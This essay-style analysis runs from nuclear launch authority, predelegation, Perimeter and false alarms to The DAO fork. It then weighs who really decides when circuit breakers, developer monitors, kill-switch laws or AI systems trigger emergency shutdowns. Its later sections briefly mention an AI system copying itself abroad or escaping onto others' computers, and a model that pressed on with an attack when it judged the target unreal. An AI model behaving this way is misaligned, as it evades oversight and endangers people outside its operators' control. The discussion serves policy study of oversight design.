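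Each president issues new written guidance, or keeps the existing guidance, on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. Planners then choose targets and weapons, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The resulting strike options go into a "black book" in the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president. Jimmy Carter complained that an early version was too dense to use quickly, and a former aide to Bill Clinton compared the simplified one to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can ask for an option that isn't in the book, but in a crisis planners would have time to design only a small strike.

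If another country attacked, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the missile launches almost at once. Ground radars can confirm them about ten minutes after launch.
2. Officers at several command centers compare the data and bring more senior people into a conference call, and eventually the president.
3. The president chooses an option or decides to wait.
4. The president proves his identity with a code on a card called the "biscuit".
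5. The Pentagon's command center sends the forces an encrypted order, which takes about a minute.
6. Launch crews check the order against codes in their safes. Land-based missiles could leave two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall them.

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. After subtracting the time needed for other steps, analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch.

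Launch crews can do little to stop an order they doubt. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would leave even if the other three crews refused. The crews also wouldn't know why the president had given the order. Any useful doubt has to come earlier, from the people who read the warning data or talk to the president.

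The president's role resembles that of Schmitt's sovereign, who decides when an emergency exists. Schmitt thought nobody could plan the responses to such an emergency, but the black book sets out responses of this kind in advance. American policy leaves the trigger almost entirely open. It reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", and the president decides what those are.

### Eisenhower's permission in advance

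In the 1950s the United States had poor warning systems and no reliable way to send a president's order to distant forces. Dwight Eisenhower therefore delegated some of his authority in advance. In April 1956 he let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He approved broader guidelines in 1957 and detailed instructions to senior commanders in 1959.

According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), a commander could use nuclear weapons without a further order from the president only against a major attack on American territory or major American forces, and only if he could not reach the president or had no time to. The permission lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. A 1957 draft that Wellerstein (2020) summarizes in *Authorization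 for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* also limited the size and number of weapons to what was needed for the military targets, and required the commander to report their use immediately.

Commanders had the most freedom where a mistake would do the least harm. According to a 1964 memorandum from the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, published by the National Security Archive, they could fire on incoming bombers, or on submarines about to launch missiles, without consulting the president. Those targets were in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, far from cities. If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas and nobody could reach the president, commanders there could strike the attackers but not automatically attack Soviet territory. If the Soviet Union struck the United States itself, the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based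 missiles, had instructions to attack Soviet territory if he could not reach the president.

Eisenhower worried about misuse and kept tightening the language of the instructions so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought delegating to a "local commander" would be "getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and they had to certify that they had shown them to no one else.

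Even so, the wording mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad, so a commander losing to Soviet tanks in West Germany could have started a nuclear war. In January 1961 Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might do this on his own initiative.

Another set of orders, code-named Furtherance, provided for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In October 1968, all the advisers at a meeting with Lyndon Johnson urged him to revise the orders, and he told commanders to answer conventional attacks with conventional forces only. Later presidents withdrew more of the authority, and the last formal predelegation seems to have ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually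 recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better communications had also reduced the benefits.

Eisenhower's instructions had most of the parts of a good emergency arrangement, including a condition for acting, a list of who could act, limits on what they could do and an end point, but they lacked outside review. Johnson publicly denied in 1964 that any such authority existed, and historians first wrote about the instructions in the early 1980s. Members of Congress who didn't know about the gap for conventional attacks could not ask anyone to close it. A secret predelegation for AI emergencies would have the same weakness.

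### The Soviet system called Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. During the 1980s their engineers built Perimeter. The best available accounts describe it as less automatic than its popular image, a doomsday machine that could fire by itself. The table combines details from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) and ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.

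| Step | Human or automatic |
|---|---|
| Officials switch the system on during a crisis | Human |
| Sensors look for the shaking, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions | Automatic |
| The system tries to contact political and military leaders | Automatic |
| If nobody answers, a few officers in a deep bunker can launch command rockets | Human |
| The rockets transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos | Automatic |

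Much of this account comes from Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, and from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). Russia has not released the records that would confirm it, so outsiders can't be sure how much freedom the officers had to refuse.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who sees a doubtful warning may fire at once for fear of dying before he can retaliate. If he knows that retaliation will follow his death, he can wait to learn whether the missiles are real. Guaranteed central bank loans would calm banks in the same way. But Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, was uneasy that the system would rely on so much automation and leave the launch orders with so few people. Those people would also be deciding after every superior who might correct them had stopped answering.

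### What the screens showed

Warning officers deal with doubtful signals all the time. In 1980 two U.S. senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted the conference calls that American command posts held to assess them. The figures run from January 1979 to June 1980:

| Type of call | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine evaluation of a signal or a change to the sensors | 3,703 |
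| Evaluation of a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, with more senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 |

None of the four threat assessments involved an actual attack. One followed a real Soviet training launch, and another began when a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launched off the Oregon coast. That alarm woke William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, at four in the morning on October 3, 1979. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalls wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

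A worse alarm came five weeks later, on November 9, when software simulating a Soviet attack somehow reached the live screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the display showed what officers would expect from an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and missiles. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard.

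Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom telephoned his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report first 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Kimball (2019) dates this call to June 1980 instead, so historians are still unsure of basic facts about this famous false alarm. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. But according to a heading in another National Security Archive publication, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the officers had an obvious reason to prefer the calmer one.

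The alarm of June 3, 1980, was easier to doubt. At 2:26 a.m. the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. A failed 46-cent chip was putting the digit 2 in place of zeros in routine messages. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, but within minutes officers at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers on the screens changed without a sensible pattern, and the attack shown varied from one command post to another. The fault recurred on June 6, when technicians ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause.

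Documents that the National Security Archive (2018) released confirm that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike in 1983, the year of the best-known Soviet alarm. Shortly after midnight on September 26, a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to advise his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had confirmed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

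On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled a submarine missile. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russia was close to launching anything.

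In most of these cases somebody had a second, independent source of information. This mattered most in November 1979, when the pattern on the screens was believable. American officials learned to give up a little speed for a better chance of being right. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's reports with data straight from the sensors under most conditions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also told commands not to move forces on computer-generated warnings without confirmation, according to a military history in the National Security Archive collection.

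### What averted launches can prove

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors might have ended differently during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

We can't settle this from the record, because a full nuclear war would have left few people to study the alarm that caused it. Four safe outcomes are also weak evidence of a safe system. The true risk may have been far lower, but even if each of the alarms of 1979, June 3, 1980, 1983 and 1995 had carried a 20 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 41 percent chance of all four ending safely (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

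Officers have also never been tested on the opposite mistake, dismissing a real attack as a false alarm. Every warning so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all would have a perfect record. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled stray data so well in June could have recognized a real attack that followed it, but did not answer.

A machine built to fire when NORAD's screens showed a massive attack would have fired on a false alarm in November 1979. Engineers could have made it wait for radar to confirm the attack, but that would have added some of the officers' caution and the delay that came with it.

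### Permanent exception or lawful delegation

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. The U.S. Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war so that many people must consent before the country kills on a large scale. A weapon that one person can order into use within minutes removes that consent. On Scarry's reading, Americans live permanently under the unlimited power that Schmitt reserved for the exception. She defended preparing for emergencies in an earlier book, but she thinks no procedure can restore this consent and wants nuclear weapons abolished.

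Defenders of sole authority see it as an ordinary delegation to an elected commander in chief. They argue that deterrence depends on enemies believing the United States can answer a surprise attack, and that a committee might not respond in time. Sole authority also keeps the decision away from generals, which was one of Truman's reasons for claiming it. Knight-Boyle reluctantly concludes that it may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, though she takes this as a reason to eliminate them.

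The defenders' argument from speed applies only when missiles are on their way, but the president can also order nuclear weapons to be used first. A president considering first use faces no ten-minute limit and could usually consult Congress, yet the law requires no more consultation than it does when missiles are coming. Scarry's description is therefore closer to the truth for first use. Kennedy once said that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision and that "history had given him this power".

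Several members of Congress have tried to add a check on first use. A bill from Ted Lieu, who also wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, and Senator Ed Markey would require congressional approval for a first strike. Representative Scott Peters would have the defense secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would also require the attorney general to certify the order, except "under conditions of enemy attack".

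Knight-Boyle objects that officials might argue about whether an attack was under way when they should be responding to it. Limiting the commander in chief during a war could be unconstitutional, and a second official might be dead, unreachable or unable to agree with the president. The check might also be weak if the president appointed that official. Some of these objections are much weaker when no attack is in progress, because delay then does little harm. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by Richard Nixon's behavior, told officers to check any launch order with him or with Henry Kissinger. He had no clear legal power to require this, which suggests that officials will improvise a requirement for a second person's approval if the law doesn't provide one.

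Other proposals would give the president more time. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert and end the option of launching on a warning. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, replies that two countries with their missiles off alert would race to restore them in a crisis, and the winner might strike first. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president orders retaliation at once but the military carries it out at a set later time. If the warning proved false, the president could presumably cancel the order. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because of its effects on deterrence and allies' confidence.

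### Promises about AI and human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on the details in government, says American policy already ruled out handing that decision to a machine. A month later, Congress stated as policy in its annual defense law that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it set no penalty for violations. Congress did not pass a stricter bill that Markey, Lieu and others proposed in 2023, which would have banned spending on any system that let AI launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

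Donald Trump and Xi reached a wider understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

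New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may have better prospects than agreements on AI or nuclear weapons alone.

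A human decision is a weak safeguard if the person has nothing to check the machine against. In June 1980 officers could compare NORAD's processed report with the sensors. If one AI system combined all the data into a single assessment, the president could still make the decision but have no good way to check that assessment. Dumbacher considers inaccurate information the main danger of AI in nuclear systems. A useful agreement would therefore protect independent sources of warning as well as the human role in giving the order.

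### Doubt, speed and AI shutdowns

Nobody can undo a nuclear launch, and nearly all the warnings that might prompt one are false, so a few minutes for people to question what their screens showed have been worth more than a faster response. The Americans made an exception for starting bomber engines, which a duty controller could order because crews can switch engines off again. Even that carried some risk, since Soviet officers might have noticed the preparations and begun their own.

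Most AI shutdowns can be reversed, like starting the engines. If an alarm proves false, the operator can turn the model back on, so the nuclear record is not an argument against automatically halting a developer's test. It is a better argument against automatic orders to delete a model, cut power to a hospital or sabotage computers in another country. It applies most strongly to retaliation against a government that officials wrongly blame for an AI system's attack.

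Waiting may also be more dangerous in an AI crisis. An American president can wait to confirm a warning because submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate later. A government that waits while an AI system copies itself abroad may have no way to respond effectively later. The government could let a duty officer disconnect the system at once, as Eisenhower let air defense commanders fire on bombers far from cities. Irreversible steps would wait until senior officials had confirmed the danger.

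## Whether automation hands the decision to designers

A duty officer who disconnects an AI system can explain the decision afterward. If a circuit breaker disconnects it instead, nobody makes a decision at the time, but someone chose the breaker's settings, perhaps years earlier and for reasons nobody recorded. A follower of Schmitt can argue that whoever chose the settings was the real sovereign.

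### Who programs the machine

Schmitt came close to this argument in a 1965 essay on Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who asked who shall judge when people disagree. *Automatic Leviathan* (Guilhot, 2020) recounts that Schmitt thought it absurd to call a traffic light's changes from red to green a series of official decisions. He wrote that a machine can supply answers but cannot ask who should judge. With machines, Hobbes's question therefore becomes who poses the question and who programs the machine.

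Guilhot thinks Schmitt missed how much followed from this. Schmitt treated the machine as outside the decision, but in Guilhot's view a machine's design extends an earlier decision and also hides it.

Suppose that in March an engineer sets a breaker to disconnect a data center when its outgoing traffic exceeds ten gigabytes an hour. In October the breaker trips, and a hospital loses its AI service. The engineer decided what would count as an emergency when she chose the sensor and the limit, and she decided the response when she chose disconnection. Schmitt gave both of these decisions to the sovereign. The hospital has never heard of the engineer, though, whereas people usually know who their sovereign is.

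A lower threshold causes more needless halts and a higher one misses more crises, and engineering can't determine how many hospitals it is worth disrupting to prevent one disaster. The sociologist Helmut Schelsky, whom Schmitt was answering, was therefore wrong about thresholds when he argued that nobody really decides in a technical age because technical requirements dictate the solution. Ghins (2024), in *Under the Sign of Automatic Decision*, argues that constant decision-making becomes so hard to bear that it serves to justify automation. This may be one reason officials would leave the choice of threshold to an engineer and call it technical.

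### The legislature, the engineers and the override

The engineer, the legislature that required the breaker, and whoever can override it can each be said to make the decision. How much each one decides depends on what the others have left open.

If a statute requires data centers to disconnect at "a dangerous level" of traffic, engineers could defend any limit from one gigabyte an hour to a hundred, and their choice will decide most cases. If the statute sets the limit at ten gigabytes an hour and specifies where to measure the traffic and what to disconnect, engineers have little left to do but build the breaker properly. They may still build it badly, but that would be a mistake in carrying out the legislature's decision and wouldn't make the decision theirs.

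A decisionist would probably say that the person with the override holds the decision, since the statute and the settings work only as long as that person chooses not to override them. Even Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, needed officials to switch it on. The argument is strong if the person is accountable to nobody, but weaker in a ten-second crisis, which ends before anyone can use the override.

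Schmitt also tied sovereignty to the borderline case rather than to routine, in a passage that Owen's *Details, Details, Details* takes as its starting point. So a breaker that trips every month because of ordinary overloads doesn't make anyone sovereign. Who made the decision matters when a halt is very damaging, or when the system does something nobody expected and people have to choose whether to let the result stand.

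### The attack on The DAO

That choice arose in 2016 on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and check). Ethereum has its own currency, ether, and can run programs called smart contracts that move ether automatically. In April of that year, a company called Slock.it created an investment fund, The DAO, as a set of smart contracts. Investors voted on which projects to support, and the code made the payments.

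The fund raised about $150 million in 28 days, according to *Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018). Its terms stated that no explanation or other document could add to the obligations in the code, and that the code took precedence if the website described it differently. Several people warned of security risks, and the fund's curators called for a pause in funding proposals.

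On June 17, an attacker was already emptying the fund when Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, published *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016). The fund paid out ether before reducing the recipient's balance, so the attacker could collect the same ether many times in a single transaction. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, worth about $55 million, or about 30 percent of the fund. But the ether went into a copy of the fund whose rules prevented an immediate withdrawal, so people had time to argue about how to respond.

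Some wanted to do nothing, arguing that "code is law". Others wanted to freeze the ether. A third group wanted to take it back through a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's own rules that splits the record in two unless everyone adopts it. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the ether was a legitimate gain under the fund's terms. The letter's authenticity is disputed, but the terms did have that awkward consequence.

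On July 15, Jeffrey Wilcke of the Ethereum Foundation, which supported Ethereum's development, published the plan for the fork. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. A vote among ether holders would set the default option in the main software. But the foundation chose when to count the votes. Reijers and colleagues report that the count came within 12 hours of the vote's opening and covered only about 5 percent of ether holders.

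The fork took place 33 days after the attack became public, on July 20. It moved about 12 million ether, including money that well-meaning hackers had taken to protect it, into a contract that paid investors back. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) called this an "irregular state change" and reported that roughly 85 percent of miners, whose computers add new transactions to the record, were working on the new version. The rest kept the old record going under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether.

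### Who was sovereign on Ethereum?

Reijers and colleagues compare Ethereum's rules with the legal theory of Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist and opponent of Schmitt. Kelsen thought that a law is valid if the right procedure produced it, whatever its content. Ethereum's computers likewise check only whether a transaction follows the rules, not whether it is fair. Schmitt had mocked this picture of law as a machine that "now runs by itself", and the attack seemed to confirm his doubts.

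They find four similarities with Schmitt's state of exception. One person's act had disrupted normal conditions, and the existing rules offered no way to repair the damage. A group of developers in effect declared the emergency when they worked out in a private channel how to get the major exchanges to stop trading. The fork then created a new order. They also note that Ethereum, unlike a modern democracy, had no rules on who could declare an emergency and no public offices such as president or judge.

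They conclude that the core developers and the foundation were already acting as Ethereum's sovereign before the fork, and that users who installed the new software only legitimized a decision made on their behalf. This is persuasive about how much power the developers had, because they set the options, the timetable and the default, and most people accept defaults.

But it goes too far as an account of sovereignty. Miners could refuse the new software, and some did. Anyone who disliked the fork could stay on the old record and keep their ether there, which Schmitt's sovereign wouldn't allow. Reijers and colleagues accept that leaving was easy but expect it to become harder as people depend more on such systems. AI services are already closer to that situation, since a hospital can't keep using a hosted model after the developer has switched it off.

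The DAO is also poor evidence that the fund's engineers made the important decision. They wrote the flaw into the code unknowingly, and nobody chose to give an attacker 3.6 million ether. People who could change Ethereum's rules later had to choose whether to let the result stand or reverse it, which suggests that the override mattered more than the original design.

### Why some users refused the fork

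People could stay behind without defending theft. *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice* (Arvicco, 2016) compares "code is law" to the law of gravity. If you push a piano out of a window, it will fall, but a judge can still send you to prison for killing a passer-by. On this view, Ethereum should record every transaction and leave punishment and compensation to ordinary courts.

Arvicco also asks who would decide what counts as theft, by what procedure, and how those decisions could be appealed. Making a single exception seemed even worse, because nobody could explain why these victims deserved help and others didn't. Fortune (2016) reported that some critics did offer an explanation, objecting that influential supporters of the fork had put their own money into The DAO and stood to benefit.

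Ethereum Classic (2016) complained in its declaration of independence that August that the developers had called the vote unofficial and then relied on it. Its supporters would accept changes to Ethereum's rules for technical repairs and upgrades, but not to reverse a transaction. This principle is clear, but someone would still have to decide which changes were technical.

"Code is law" doesn't settle the dispute by itself because, as Myers points out in *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*, Ethereum also runs on code, which people can change. If code is law at that level too, the fork was as lawful as the theft. Keeping the old record was therefore also a human choice, though its supporters could at least say they had announced the rule before they knew whom it would help.

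### When a threshold counts as legislation

This last point supports the best reply to the claim that designers are sovereign. When people make a general rule in advance, publish it and can later revise it, they are legislating. They don't know exactly who will benefit or lose, and they may have to live under the rule themselves. Schmitt's sovereign, by contrast, decides on a particular case, knowing the people and facts involved.

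Wilcke's plan for the fork was a decision of the second kind, because it listed the accounts that would lose their ether. A rule delaying any withdrawal of more than 5 percent of a fund by two weeks would have been legislation, because nobody writing it would have needed to know who the attacker would be. Such a rule might also have stopped the attack.

General rules and single decisions differ by degree. A law that covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue looks general, but in a small country it might apply to only one company. A rule also can't really be revised if its first use destroys something irreplaceable. An automatic order to delete a model would be close to a single decision, because nobody could apply an improved order to the same model.

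Three questions help test whether an automatic response can be called legislation. Did a public body openly adopt the threshold? Can the people it affects contest it? Does law bind whoever holds the override? The table applies these questions to The DAO, to the stock-market halts whose levels the exchanges set with the regulator's approval, and to two arrangements for AI. Lieu's bill gives an official a power rather than creating an automatic response, but the same questions apply because the company builds the switch.

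| Arrangement | Open adoption by a public body | A way to contest it | Legal limits on the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO | No, though anyone could read the code | None in the code | None specific to it |
| American stock-market halts | Yes | Public comments on proposed rules | Changes need the regulator's approval |
| A developer's own AI monitor | Usually not | Usually not | Mostly company policy |
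| Shutdown under Lieu's bill | Yes for the trigger, no for the details of the switch | Yes for the company, but no stated procedure for its users | Court review, but no end date |

The DAO's code was public, but this helped its investors little. Few of them could have found the flaw by reading it. Publication is useful only if someone who can find a mistake also has a way to get it corrected, and the people who warned about The DAO had no way to do so.

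### Monitors that developers run

An AI developer that monitors its own systems usually chooses what to look for, how suspicious an action must be before the monitor blocks it, and who can restart the system. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff stopped and then restarted the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and no outsider had a say in either decision. *Lecture I* (2024), a philosophical study of government by algorithm, observes that private bodies usually exercise this kind of power, while the leading theories of when power is justified were written with states and laws in mind.

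This matters most when a missed attack would hurt people outside the company, because the company is then choosing how much risk others should bear, a kind of choice that legislatures exist to make.

Even if the exact settings must stay secret, a regulator could publish the standard a monitor must meet, such as catching at least 95 percent of staged attacks and interrupting legitimate work no more than once a month. Inspectors could check the settings in confidence. The public would then have adopted the balance between missed attacks and needless interruptions, and engineers would look for the best way to achieve it.

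The person who receives the alarms may have less power than the rules suggest. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws on the history of imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide while officials gained control over what information reached them. In the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs began as messengers and came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. An AI monitor could have a similar effect. If it finds 10,000 odd events overnight and shows the duty officer 20, the officer can decide only about those 20, and whoever designed the ranking has decided about the rest.

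Niu argues that this gradually erodes a ruler's ability even to recognize an exception. He compares ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These countries may have hidden failures inside the bureaucracy or had fewer of them. Ten countries and a database built from news reports are too little evidence to tell which, so his historical argument is more convincing than his statistics.

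### Switches built by the companies they restrain

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would order a shutdown, but the company would build and maintain the means of carrying it out. DW points out that this arrangement would still rely on the cooperation of private, profit-seeking companies. A company's engineering could also determine how quickly officials could shut a system down.

The developer's intentions also help define the emergency, because the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives counts a system's behavior as a loss of control only if the system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. A system that did something terrible on purpose for its developer would not meet that definition, although it might meet another part of the trigger. In a doubtful case, the best evidence of the developer's intentions would probably come from the developer, which would have a strong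 interest in the outcome.

The bill gives the company a way to challenge an order but gives none to a customer whose account the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk. Under the bill, freedom of information laws also don't cover the nonpublic information that companies submit. Some of that information should stay secret, but a blanket exemption makes it hard for outsiders to learn who chose a setting and whether it worked.

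The bill limits the company's influence, but how much would depend largely on what the Secretary chose to require. The Secretary would write the rules on shutdown capability and revise them every year, and could demand documents and testimony. Rules that set a maximum shutdown time and required an independent test before any emergency would leave the company much less room to decide through its engineering.

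### AI systems that judge emergencies

A breaker with a fixed limit compares traffic with that limit, so anyone who knows both numbers can work out what it will do. The person who set the limit therefore settled the case in advance. An AI system that judges whether an emergency exists works differently. It might read network records, messages between agents and a description of the test the agents are supposed to be taking, and then conclude that an attack is under way.

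Here the AI system judges whether the facts fit the rule. The response is still automatic in that no human approves it, but nobody has settled beforehand what will trigger it. The legislature authorized the system to decide without specifying what it should conclude. The engineers trained or selected the system, but its conclusion may surprise them as much as anyone else. Like parents hiring a babysitter, they chose who would make the decisions, though they may find the system's decisions harder to predict than a babysitter's.

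The case for pre-authorization is weakest here. Schmitt said that a constitution can at most name who will decide on the exception, and a law that hands the decision to an AI system does nearly that. If the system can also choose the response, as it might in the central bank facility that Danielsson and Uthemann expect, it makes both of the sovereign's decisions, whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. Such a system may be the only decider in the first minute of a crisis, even if "sovereign" is an odd word for something its operator can retrain the next week.

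A rule should also treat like cases alike, and AI systems don't always do so. One of Anthropic's models abandoned an attack after deciding that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran the attack, the model usually continued. A system that gives different answers to the same evidence isn't applying a rule that the public could have adopted. Before anyone connects the system to a switch, testers could show it the same records 100 times and count how often its answer changes.

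Officials may also defer to the AI system too readily. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the historian Timothy Snyder, who warns that whoever can declare a state of exception by appealing to a form of reasoning higher than the people's "can change the regime". A president who wanted to take over data centers could say that the best available AI system had detected an emergency. Few people could check the claim, and those who doubted it would seem to be disputing a system that reasons better than they do.

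Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that the power of autonomous AI is neither legal nor illegal, since an algorithm is not a legal person and punishment cannot influence it. If so, asking whether legislators or designers decide would not help much, because neither would control that power. But the law has long controlled things it can't punish, such as dogs and boilers, through their owners. A statute can forbid a company to let an AI system cut off electricity without human approval. Veitch's argument is stronger for a system that has escaped onto other people's computers, where no responsible operator remains for the law to bind.

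AI judgment can still be useful because it may recognize an attack that no fixed limit would catch. Legislators could restrict the AI to brief, reversible halts, publish the question it must answer and have its records kept for a court. Anyone confirming a longer halt would need evidence from a source other than the AI.

### How to find out who decided

Investigators could measure how much the designers of a breaker decided by taking 50 past incidents, including some in which the breaker did not trip, and working out what would have happened under every setting the law allowed. If the result changed in 30 of the 50, the engineers' choice of setting mattered more than the statute, while a change in only two would mean that the statute had determined nearly every result. This method works for breakers with fixed limits, but if an AI system made the decision, investigators would also have to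 run each incident many times, because some of the differences would come from the system's inconsistency.

How a mistake is corrected also shows who holds the decision. If a breaker wrongly cuts off a hospital and an engineer quietly raises the limit the next morning, the decision has moved to the designers. It stays where it was if the hospital can demand an explanation and the engineer can't change anything until a public body has voted for the new limit.

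A regulator could test the staff who hold the override by staging false alarms without warning them. The staff are still making the decision if they catch most of the errors, but if they approve nearly every halt, including those with obvious errors, the alarm's designers are making it.

The override would look like sovereign power if a president switched off a legally required breaker, a court ordered him to restore it, and it stayed off. If he restored it, the final decision would have been the law's, even though he controlled the switch.
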